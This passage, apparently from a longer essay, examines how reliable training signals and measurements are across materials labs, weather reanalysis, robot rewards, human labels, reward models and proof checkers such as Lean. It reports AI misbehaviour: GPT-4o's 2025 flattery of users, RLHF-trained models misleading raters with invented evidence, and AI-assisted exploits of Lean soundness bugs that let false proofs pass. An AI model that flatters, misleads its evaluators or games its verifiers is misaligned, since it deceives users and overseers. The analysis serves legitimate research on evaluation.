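For some compounds, even an expert couldn't have told from the X-rays whether the target was present. X-rays scatter off electrons, and a tin atom has 50 and an antimony atom has 51. A lead compound with tin and antimony in fixed positions therefore gives almost the same pattern as one where they are mixed at random. Leeman and colleagues point out that the random version is a relative of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. They object more generally that the A-Lab team looked for evidence of the target without testing whether known compounds would explain the pattern equally well.

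Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 that a human could certainly do a better refinement, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied formally in 2026 in *Author Correction*, saying that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and found that the platform was right about 36 of its 40 reported successes, while X-rays alone couldn't settle the other four. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The paper now reports 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%, and its title no longer includes "novel".

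Part of this disagreement is about what A-Lab was supposed to measure. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in either an ordered or a partly disordered form, because the database of predictions contains only ordered crystals. The magnesium nickel oxide is a success by that definition but an already known material by the critics'. Better X-ray data wouldn't settle which definition to use. The dispute over the poor fits, however, is about whether the compound was there at all. On that question, the team's reanalysis, which outside reviewers checked, makes it hard to maintain that A-Lab mostly failed to make its targets. But the critics were right about novelty, and right that nobody should have relied on the automated analysis alone.

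### How later laboratories check their products

Ceder's group has since built a program that searches through combinations of known crystals and refines the promising ones (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025, *Dara*). When several combinations fit about equally well, the program lists them all so that researchers can decide between them using expert judgment or another instrument.

*Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) used Dara at A-Lab to test an old rule of thumb that two solids start to react at about two thirds of the lower melting point. Robots heated 1,035 pairs of common ingredients to roughly that temperature. Dara identified the products, and human experts checked the results and redid the refinement by hand where they disagreed. Only 25.3% of the 1,000 usable samples had reacted.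 The other 35 were unusable because they had melted, fused or turned to glass, or gave poor patterns. The paper calls 25.3% a lower bound because melted samples may well have reacted. If all 35 had reacted, the figure would be 27.8%.

The team was equally careful to treat each yes-or-no result as a limit on the starting temperature instead of an exact value. A pair that has reacted by 600 degrees must have started at or below 600, and a pair that hasn't must start above it. These results were crude but still good evidence. A statistical model trained on such limits, including some from the literature, predicted the starting temperature of 26 other reactions with an average error of 88 degrees, against 131 for the old rule.

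Other laboratories still act on automated analysis first and check it later. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), AI agents based on a language model proposed new battery materials, and software passed the X-ray and conductivity results straight back to them. People rechecked all the X-ray patterns after the campaign of 352 samples. The software had found the main compounds every time, though it sometimes fitted several compounds to a single peak or missed small impurities. The number of samples with both high purity and good conductivity rose from one in the first 75 that the agents proposed to four in the last 75. The agents often explained differences in conductivity by how the metal atoms were ordered. Nobody could test these explanations because the laboratory had no instrument that could detect the ordering, which was also the main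 problem in 2023.

A second instrument helps most if it works on a different principle. The agents in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) examine electron microscope images alongside X-ray patterns. The system in *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) attaches probabilities to its compound labels and takes advice from people during the search. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey, recommends running independent tests and counting a laboratory's attempted syntheses, reported candidates and confirmed compounds separately.

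### Weather records that are part forecast

A-Lab's software interpreted real X-rays, but much of the data used to train AI weather forecasting systems comes from a physical model of the atmosphere. Since 2022, these systems have learned mainly from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with such a model. The most widely used reanalysis, ERA5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives hourly values at every point on a global grid, including stretches of ocean where there was no thermometer.

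The method of blending is called data assimilation. In its simplest form, meteorologists run the model forward to get a short forecast, then move the forecast part of the way towards what instruments observed:

analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the observation is more reliable than the forecast. If their typical errors are σ_o and σ_f, then

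K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_o²)

Suppose the forecast for a grid square is 12 degrees, with a typical error of 1, and a thermometer in the square reads 14. The thermometer may be accurate to a tenth of a degree where it stands, but its typical error as an estimate for the whole square is 2. K is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the reanalysis value is 12.4 degrees. Full-scale systems do this for millions of values at once. ECMWF pioneered the operational use of 4D-Var, a version that estimates the starting conditions from which the model best reproduces all the observations over a period of hours.

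The calculation also shows how the model's biases carry over into a reanalysis. If the model always runs 1 degree too cold in that square, the observations correct only a fifth of the error, and the reanalysis is 0.8 degrees too cold on average. Far from any instrument, it is the full degree too cold. Meteorologists can remove a bias only if they know about it. An AI system trained on this record will learn the bias too. If researchers then score its forecasts against the same reanalysis, a correct forecast will look 0.8 degrees too warm, while one that reproduces the bias will appear to have no error.

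Yet systems trained this way often forecast better than physical models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, reports that GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, beat ECMWF's main physical forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The evidence is less clear for extreme weather. A trained system can outdo the physical model that helped produce its training data because the reanalysis for a Thursday includes Thursday's observations, which no forecast made on Monday could use. The physical model's errors limit the trained system only where observations haven't corrected them.

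### Forecasting from observations alone

Some researchers have tried to leave out the physical model. This is hard because raw observations are noisy and unevenly spread. *DAWP* (2025) notes that, unlike radar images of rain, observations of the whole atmosphere don't arrive on a regular grid. GraphDOP was an early global system that learned only from observations. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) uses methods from conventional forecasting to work out how much each type of observation affects GraphDOP's errors.

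According to *Huracan* (2025), GraphDOP and similar systems hadn't matched the best conventional forecasts. The paper reports that Huracan goes from observations to a forecast in minutes and rivals a complete conventional forecasting system. A system that starts from observations can still have learned from reanalysis. ObsCast, a regional system, uses no physical model in either training or forecasting. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) tested it over Europe and the contiguous United States. ObsCast's estimates of current conditions agreed better with independent observations than existing products did, and its forecasts matched or beat the main operational systems for the first 18 hours.

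This is good evidence that useful training data doesn't have to pass through a physical model of the atmosphere, at least for regions with many instruments and for forecasts of less than a day. But the observations still depend on models of the instruments. A weather satellite, for example, detects radiation, and someone has to calibrate the detector. Removing the physical model also removes a way to find faulty instruments, which many forecasting centres do by comparing observations with forecasts. If a thermometer's readings suddenly diverge from the forecast while its neighbours' readings don't, it has probably broken. ObsCast's developers can compare neighbouring instruments directly, but they can't check a lone buoy in the ocean this way.

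### Can a simulation measure anything?

When a reanalysis gives the temperature over an empty stretch of ocean, it isn't obvious whether anyone has measured that temperature. Philosophers used to worry mainly that theory contaminates measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the opposite worry, which Tal calls the problem of observational grounding. Once we accept that measurement needs a good deal of theory, we have to explain what connection with observation it needs to serve as evidence.

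The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued in 2009 that some computer simulations can count as measurements. Even simple measurements depend on models, as when physicists use a pendulum to measure gravity. A pendulum that swings 10 degrees to each side takes about 0.2% longer per swing than the textbook formula predicts, and ignoring this makes the measured gravity wrong by about 0.4%. If measuring already includes corrections from a model, it is hard to say how much modelling is too much. In 2017, Wendy Parker argued that a simulation on its own isn't a measurement but can be part of one, and she treated data assimilation as a measuring practice still under development.

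Parker's position seems better because it explains why the estimated temperature over the ocean is more than a guess. No instrument received a signal from that patch of air, but instruments did make observations around it, and different observations would have changed the estimate. The estimate is also about air that existed at a particular time. It also satisfies Mari's rule that a calculation is a measurement only if its inputs come from the actual case, if "the actual case" can include the surrounding atmosphere.

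Unlike a physical sensor, Silver and Sutton's materials simulator computes the tensile strength of an alloy that may never have existed, so the alloy itself cannot affect the result. The output is a prediction of what a test would find. It can still be good evidence. If the simulator has come within 5% of the measured strength for hundreds of similar alloys, it may be more reliable than one careless test. But its evidence comes from those earlier tests, and that evidence weakens as a learner proposes alloys less like the ones tested.

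One of A-Lab's failures shows what a physical test adds. The calculations behind its targets predicted that a lanthanum manganese oxide, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, would be stable. Every attempt to make it produced LaMnO₃ instead. The same calculations predicted that LaMnO₃ would be highly unstable, although chemists have often made it. A learner rewarded by the calculations would have kept earning credit for La₅Mn₅O₁₆. The experiments gave the team a reason to doubt the calculations, even though identifying the product required software and a library of reference crystals.

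### A robot whose joint angles are known exactly

Developers can read a simulated robot's state without any sensor error, but proxies can still remain. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) followed one simulated humanoid through 13,500 rounds of training and found proxies in four places, whereas most research on faulty training signals looks only at the reward. One robot can't show how common such faults are, but most of them follow from simple arithmetic that would apply to any robot.

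The reward for standing still was exp(−v² / 0.25), where v is the robot's speed in metres per second. At 0.2 metres per second, the reward was still 0.85 of its maximum, and stepping forward made balancing easier, so the robot crept forward whenever it was supposed to stand. Adding a penalty proportional to speed cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

The second proxy was a reference motion, a sequence of poses for the robot to imitate while lifting one leg. The robot's joints could reach every pose, but with the leg up, its centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of its supporting foot, so it would fall over. Bora tried seven changes to the reward and other training settings, but none got the robot to stand on one leg. Tilting the supporting leg by 20 degrees in the reference motion brought the centre of mass to within 2 centimetres of the foot.

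The curriculum, which makes a task harder as the robot improves, had a similar fault. The robot moved up a level whenever its average error, over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees). During the leg lift, the hip missed its target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians. If it did so for 30% of the motion, it added only

1.03 × 0.3 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians

to the average. The robot kept both feet on the ground and passed all seven checks. Because the test never failed anyone, passing it carried no information about whether the robot could lift its leg.

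The last proxy was a test of how well the robot kept its balance when pushed. In one version, 88% of the simulated robots fell after a sideways push of 0.5 metres per second, but only 50% fell after a push of 2 metres per second from the same side. The program started all the robots together, so each push hit them all at the same point in their stride. Testing more robots would have given the same wrong answer with more apparent precision. When Bora randomised the timing and combined pushes from four directions, 3% of the walking robots fell after the weakest push and 47% after the strongest.

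## What do human labels measure?

When a physician marks a piece of health advice as sound, the physician is acting as a measuring instrument. The mark is the reading, and the developer uses it to infer whether the advice is sound. As with a thermometer, that inference depends on what else could have affected the reading. The advice may be ambiguous, or the physician may be stricter than most or tired from a long shift.

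### Why people give different labels

Survey researchers and psychologists have long tried to separate such influences on the answers people give. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, do the same for the labels that train AI systems. If annotator i labels item j on occasion t, then

label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true label, and β_j is the error caused by the item's difficulty, which affects every annotator. ρ_i is the error from the annotator's own lasting tendencies, and σ_ijt is the error from circumstances on the day, such as tiredness. An annotator with no medical training might always reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, and that error belongs in ρ_i. If an annotator knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is but clicks the wrong button once, the error belongs in σ_ijt.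 Most labels are categories, which can't be added, so in practice the sum gives a tendency to label correctly, and a second formula turns that tendency into a probability.

The equation assumes that each item has one true label. But one person may always find the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never, without either being wrong. To allow for this, the model replaces μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is the stable difference between annotator i's interpretation of item j and the general one.

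Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and written down their reasons. Two months later the same four reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were. An error could therefore be either a label that departed from the consensus or one that the annotator who gave it later rejected.

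When the researchers counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, ambiguity had the largest effect on the error rate. An annotator differed from the consensus on about 6% of typical clear items and about 35% of ambiguous ones. Part of that gap results from the method, because the researchers used the pattern of the labels to identify ambiguous items. When they instead counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it rejected it, ambiguous items had slightly fewer errors than clear ones. Annotators stood by their labels on the items where others disagreed with them, and this error rate depended mostly on the annotator.

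The researchers also modelled whether one annotator would accept another's label. An average judge accepted about 90% of labels on an average item. As I read their estimates, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76%, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept about 97%.

 

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual perspectives describe this task better than a single truth does, but their evidence is mixed. By their criterion, acceptance should then vary much more between pairs of people than between items, but the variance between pairs was only about a quarter of that between items. The largest differences were in strictness, and a strict judge and a lenient one can still agree about which labels are better. The researchers also acknowledge that two annotators may side with each other because they share a bad shortcut. The results,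 from four annotators on one task, show that disagreement has a structure, but the sentences may still have right answers.

How a developer should handle disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. Averaging several labels reduces the noise from tired annotators, but it doesn't fix a badly worded item, which someone has to rewrite, or remove a bias that all the annotators share.

### What agreement shows

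Developers often check labels by giving the same items to two people and counting how often they agree. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so many researchers report Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two physicians each mark half of the advice sound and half unsound, and they agree on 80% of it. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Now suppose each marks 90% of the advice sound. By chance, they would both say "sound" 81% of the time and both say "unsound" 1% of the time, for a total of 82%. The same 80% agreement then gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

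Kappa can be perfect even when many labels are wrong. Suppose both physicians learned from the same outdated textbook that people with back pain should stay in bed. Of 100 pieces of advice, they wrongly approve the 20 that recommend bed rest and grade the other 80 correctly, approving some and rejecting others. They agree every time, so kappa is 1, but a fifth of the labels are wrong. A third physician who used the same textbook would agree too, just as another thermometer from the mountain town would have matched the others.

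Experts sometimes agree less than this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, scoring eight aspects of each response. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

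A low correlation can arise partly because the responses are all about equally good, even when the raters are careful. But that wouldn't explain why some raters consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context.

Averaging psychiatrists' scores can hide what they think. Suppose a chatbot answers a distressed user with only a crisis line number, and one psychiatrist scores this reply 5 while another scores it 1. Both consider a second, vague reply mediocre and score it 3. Each reply averages 3, so a model trained on the averages would treat them as equally good, which neither psychiatrist believes.

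### Construct validity

Psychologists call something like intelligence or trust a construct, and have spent decades asking how to tell whether a test measures one. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking a test against a network of expected relations. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, explain that theory or background knowledge should imply what the construct correlates with, what it predicts, what it differs from and how stable it is. For example, a measure of trust shouldn't turn out to measure income.

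Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this into a practical test in 1959. They recommended measuring several traits, each by several methods. Imagine that users rate a chatbot's answers for accuracy and friendliness, while fact-checkers separately score the accuracy and linguists score the friendliness. The correlations might be:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: users and fact-checkers | 0.25 |
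| Friendliness: users and linguists | 0.60 |
| Users only: accuracy and friendliness | 0.70 |

The users' accuracy ratings correlate much more strongly with their own friendliness ratings than with the fact-checkers' scores, so the "accuracy" column mostly records whether people liked the answer. Measuring agreement between two users with kappa would not reveal this, because both might be rating friendliness.

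The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron object that psychologists in practice lean on such correlations and neglect the theory that is supposed to make sense of them. Their main example is well-being. A questionnaire can correlate as expected with income, health and other questionnaires even if nobody has asked whether well-being consists of being satisfied with one's life. Borsboom and colleagues instead wanted evidence that the attribute causes the scores. Alexandrova and Haybron's objection also applies to chatbots, since a developer can collect excellent statistics on "helpfulness" without deciding whether it is helpful to tell people things they don't want to hear.

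Machine-learning researchers have recently taken up these ideas. According to Chew and colleagues, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued in 2021 that many failures of fairness come from a mismatch between a construct such as "risk" or "merit" and the data that stand in for it. In 2025 Wallach and others extended the argument to tests of generative AI. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced or studied benchmarks for language models, and warned that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on examples that were convenient to collect. These are faults in testing, but developers often gather training labels in much the same way.

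### From choices to a score

Raters find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a number, so developers of chatbots usually collect choices and let a reward model work out the numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, which takes a language model and modifies it to output a single score r for each answer. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

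P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the raters' choices. If 80% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Scores of 1.39 and 0 fit the data as well as 101.39 and 100, because only the gap affects the probability. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

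The gaps depend on the raters as well as the answers. When raters choose A 80% of the time, the gap is 1.39. If more careful raters chose A 95% of the time, it would be 2.94, even though neither answer had changed. We also can't tell from the gap why 20% of the choices went to B. Every rater may have been slightly unsure, or a fifth of them may firmly prefer B. Chew and colleagues write the first case as σ and the second as δ, but the formula gives 1.39 for both.

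Developers commonly check a reward model by how often it predicts choices left out of its training data. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that this check can miss serious damage. Wu randomly swapped some labels in a public preference dataset before training. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet swapping 16% was enough to halve the average score gap in a small reward model, and swapping 33% halved it in a larger one.

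The Bradley-Terry formula shows why this can happen. If 80% of raters prefer A and someone swaps a fifth of the labels, A still wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% of the time. The reward model still ranks A first, so its accuracy on this pair doesn't change, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. Wu also used the damaged models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels had been swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones. Their scores still rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two, even when the scores are meaningless.

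### Equal accuracy, different measurements

Two models can also predict equally well and still measure different things. Suppose model A reads 11 degrees when the temperature is 10, and 29 when it is 30. Model B reads 9 and 31. Both are always wrong by 1 degree, so they have the same average error. But A reads 2 degrees higher than B when the temperature is 10, and 2 degrees lower when it is 30.

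Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, calls a measurement stable if models from equally acceptable training procedures agree about the same observations. In the paper's case study, two simple models learned to infer temperature from humidity and chemical sensors at an air-quality station. The models used some of the same sensors and some different ones. Žliobaitė trained both on an early period and tested them on a later one. They had errors of similar size, estimated their uncertainty about equally well and were similarly robust to added noise, but the difference between their readings changed systematically with the temperature.

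Žliobaitė argues that in such a case neither output is a measurement, and that the disagreement can't show which model is wrong. That is right if the disagreement is the only evidence, but the station also had the true temperatures. Anyone could use them to find each model's error at 30 degrees and correct for it, as the technician did with the hospital thermometer. A reward model is harder to correct because nobody has a separate instrument for measuring the quality of an answer.

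Reward models show this kind of instability. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom".

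The researchers then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama, using the same preferences and settings for both. The difference shrank early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and some reward models that other researchers had trained by a different method still showed a large gap after more than 630,000. The researchers compared how the models ranked words, so the scale's arbitrary zero can't explain the difference. One-word answers are unusual, but earlier work found the same pattern in somewhat longer ones.

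A reward score is best understood as a model's prediction of what a certain group of raters would choose. The model had biases before it saw any of their choices, and it can pick up others from the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models favoured the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time, and traced such biases to patterns in the training data. Predicting raters' choices more accurately can't establish whether those choices indicate that an answer is true or useful.

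### Thumbs up for flattery

Whether feedback is what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement depends on what the developer wants to measure. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's reply records an experience if the developer wants to know whether the reply was pleasant to read, but it is a prejudgement if the developer wants to know whether the advice was good.

This difference mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

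Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' reaction, finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

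Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the company called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed only the ratings. The launch decision is clearer evidence. People who had used the model approved of it, while experts who were guessing at its effects had doubts that turned out to be closer to the truth. This counts against always ranking reported experience above prejudgement. Still, the experts were vague and hadn't flagged flattery, and user feedback after the launch helped the company recognise the problem within two days.

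The episode is also relevant to Silver and Sutton's proposal to let users' feedback adjust the mix of signals in the reward. This would help if a user noticed that the health assistant's advice was making them tired. But if users reward flattery, their feedback would adjust the mix of signals to produce more of it.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

Besides flattering raters, a model can win their approval by persuading them that a wrong answer is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that ordinary training on human feedback made models better at this. In one experiment, a model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. Training with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences raised human approval by 9.4 percentage points but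 barely improved correctness. People accepted wrong answers 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%. Some arguments cited evidence the model had made up.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and found that the reward model never received the passages. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, also reports that the model being trained received extracts that were usually too short for it to work out the answer. A copy they trained the same way chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then reran this experiment with full passages, a newer model and some other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

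They didn't repeat the study with people, so the original finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands for those models, but it is poor evidence about ordinary training. A reward model that can't see the passage can't check an answer against it, so it can only reward arguments that sound right. The same would be true of a human rater. Even when labellers are honest and careful, the information they see limits what their labels can measure.

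Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports the concern. It found that training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, the trained model made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements.

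### When a report is the best evidence

Human labels can be better evidence than sensor readings when the target is a person's own experience. Early scientists were right to trust the thermoscope over their skin, because they wanted to know about temperature. But if a hotel wants to know whether its guests feel cold, the guests' reports are the better evidence and the thermometer is the proxy. Likewise, if a patient says that a headache has eased from 7 out of 10 to 4, a doctor would need a very good reason to disagree. Jafari and colleagues note that psychiatrists rely on self-report to assess depression, and use biological tests mainly to rule out other explanations or guide treatment.

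Patients' ratings of their own pain still contain errors. A patient may use the number 7 differently next month, or say 4 to please the doctor. To check, the doctor can ask again later and compare the answers with how many painkillers the patient takes. Patients can also only report what they feel, and someone whose headache has gone can't feel whether the drug is harming their liver.

Labels can also be the right evidence when the target is what a group of people think. If a developer wants to know how many adults in a country find a remark offensive, disagreement between raters is part of the answer. The problem becomes one of sampling. With 100 raters chosen at random, of whom 60% are offended, the standard error is

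√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or 5 percentage points. With four raters it would be about 24 points, and no sample size would help if the raters all came from one city.

The case for labels is weaker when people have no settled view to report. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain why. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to report the switch on 91% of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak. It doesn't show that the original choices were worthless, because people could no longer see both answers, and some of their explanations still matched the one they had chosen. A rater comparing two unfamiliar paragraphs may form a preference only because the task requires one, whereas someone with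 a headache usually has an opinion about it without being asked.

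## Does passing a verifier show that an answer is right?

For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a verifier, a program that checks the answer. If a model has to split 8,633 into two smaller factors and proposes 89 and 97, the program multiplies them and checks that the product is 8,633. Researchers call training on the results of such checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. How much a pass shows depends on the verifier, because some can fully determine whether an answer is right and others are little better than a guess.

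The training works like the health assistant's, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In a common version, the model writes several answers to one problem, and the update compares each reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers pass, and one of the four passed by mistake, the update reinforces it as much as the other three. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

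This table lists the main kinds of verifier, starting with those that settle the most:

| Verifier | What it does | How a wrong answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Game rules | Computes the winner from the final position | The program has a bug |
| Proof checker | Checks every step of a formal proof | The checker has a bug, or the formal statement isn't what people meant |
| Test suite | Runs a program on chosen inputs | The program goes wrong on other inputs |
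| Answer key | Compares the final answer with a stored one | The key is wrong, or bad reasoning happens to give the right answer |
| AI judge | Reads the answer and predicts whether it is right | The answer only sounds right |

### A win at Go and the old kilogram

Some signals seem to have no gap between signal and target. A Go player who has more points at the end of the game, by the agreed method of counting, has won. No later discovery could show that the player had lost, because the rules define what winning is. We can call such a signal constitutive, meaning that it is correct by definition because the target is defined as what the signal reports. Formal proof is similar. A theorem of a formal system is a statement that follows from the axioms by permitted steps, so a correct list of those steps shows that the statement is a theorem.

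Until 2019, a metal cylinder kept outside Paris had a mass of one kilogram by definition, but someone could still make a mistake when weighing another object against it. The same distinction between a definition and the procedure for checking it applies to verifiers. The rules of Go define a win, but a program has to count the points. Similarly, the axioms and rules of logic define a theorem, and a proof checker is a tool for detecting one.

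Mathematicians don't use "theorem" to mean whatever the checker accepts, though a strict operationalist could avoid this problem by defining it that way. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a file that Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepted as a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's developers took the file as evidence of a bug in Lean, not as evidence that the conjecture is false.

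Even a perfect count in Go shows only who won under the rules in use. White gets extra points for moving second, usually 7.5 under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese ones. If Black is 7 points ahead before this compensation, Black loses by half a point with the first figure and wins by half a point with the second, though both counts are correct. If a teacher wants a program that helps beginners improve, the program's wins are only a proxy for that, whichever figure the teacher uses.

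Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, list what must hold before a checked proof about a program guarantees anything about the real system. The checker must be sound, meaning that it accepts only genuine proofs, and the axioms must be consistent. Otherwise there is a soundness gap, and the formal statement may be false even though it passed. The definitions must also express what people mean, and the mathematical model must match the system in use. If either of these conditions fails, there is a specification gap, and the statement may be true without being the one people cared about.

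### Bugs in a proof checker

Lean checks proofs with a program called the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper on a large mathematical collaboration, calls it the smallest and most trusted part of the system. A soundness bug is a fault in the kernel that lets someone prove a false statement. With one such proof, they could prove any statement at all, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction.

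Proof checkers can accept invalid proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, took the common view that it doesn't matter if language models hallucinate while writing proofs, because the checker will reject anything invalid and it is "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" it. Within eight months, people had done so several times, mostly with the help of AI. On 22 July, Lean's developers (2026) fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, and six days later they fixed the bug behind the Collatz file. In September, they closed three more ways to get a false proof accepted, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. One involved overflowing a counter, which takes at least 18 gigabytes of free RAM.

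The Collatz file had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reposts part of an account in which Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains how. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug let through the expression that the file put there. The nanoda bug had been fixed about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so the file would have fooled only people with an old version of nanoda.

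De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since it took two different bugs to defeat it. That seems right, but the usual calculation is too optimistic because it relies on the checkers' errors being independent. If they were, and each checker wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, both would accept only one in a million. But the errors can coincide when someone looks for a proof that exploits a bug in each checker. Independent programmers can also make the same mistake, and one of the September bugs was in nanoda too.

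How much these bugs matter depends on who writes the proofs. The September bugs all require deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician working in good faith is very unlikely to run into them. Lean's developers say they matter for proofs from an untrusted source. A model that earns a reward whenever Lean accepts its output ought to count as an untrusted source, especially since AI agents have already attacked the programs that grade them.

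Faults outside the kernel can also let bad proofs through. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short bogus proof that exploited a function for cutting out pieces of text, and Lean displayed it as checked. *NanoProof* (2026) describes an interface that lets programs send proofs to Lean step by step. The interface originally skipped a kernel check and accepted some wrong proofs. After an update added the check, the interface rejected some valid proofs that split into two branches. NanoProof's developers wrote a new procedure for checking partial proofs, and they run every finished proof through Lean directly. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) advises developers to use patched versions of Lean, check which axioms each proof uses, and apply the strictest available checks when a verdict serves as a training reward.

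A flawless kernel would still depend on its axioms. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians can prove it in a stronger theory, but then they have to trust the stronger theory. This is a much smaller worry than bugs, since mathematicians have used similar axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction.

### Formal statements that say something else

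Lean can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *Maestro* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents that write Lean proofs, gives an example from a collection of problems from the Putnam competition for university students. The problem concerns an infinite sum

f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …

in which every c is 0 or 1. Given that f(2/3) = 3/2, contestants have to prove that f(1/2) is irrational. Someone had typed the last part as "f 1/2", which Lean reads as f(1) divided by 2.

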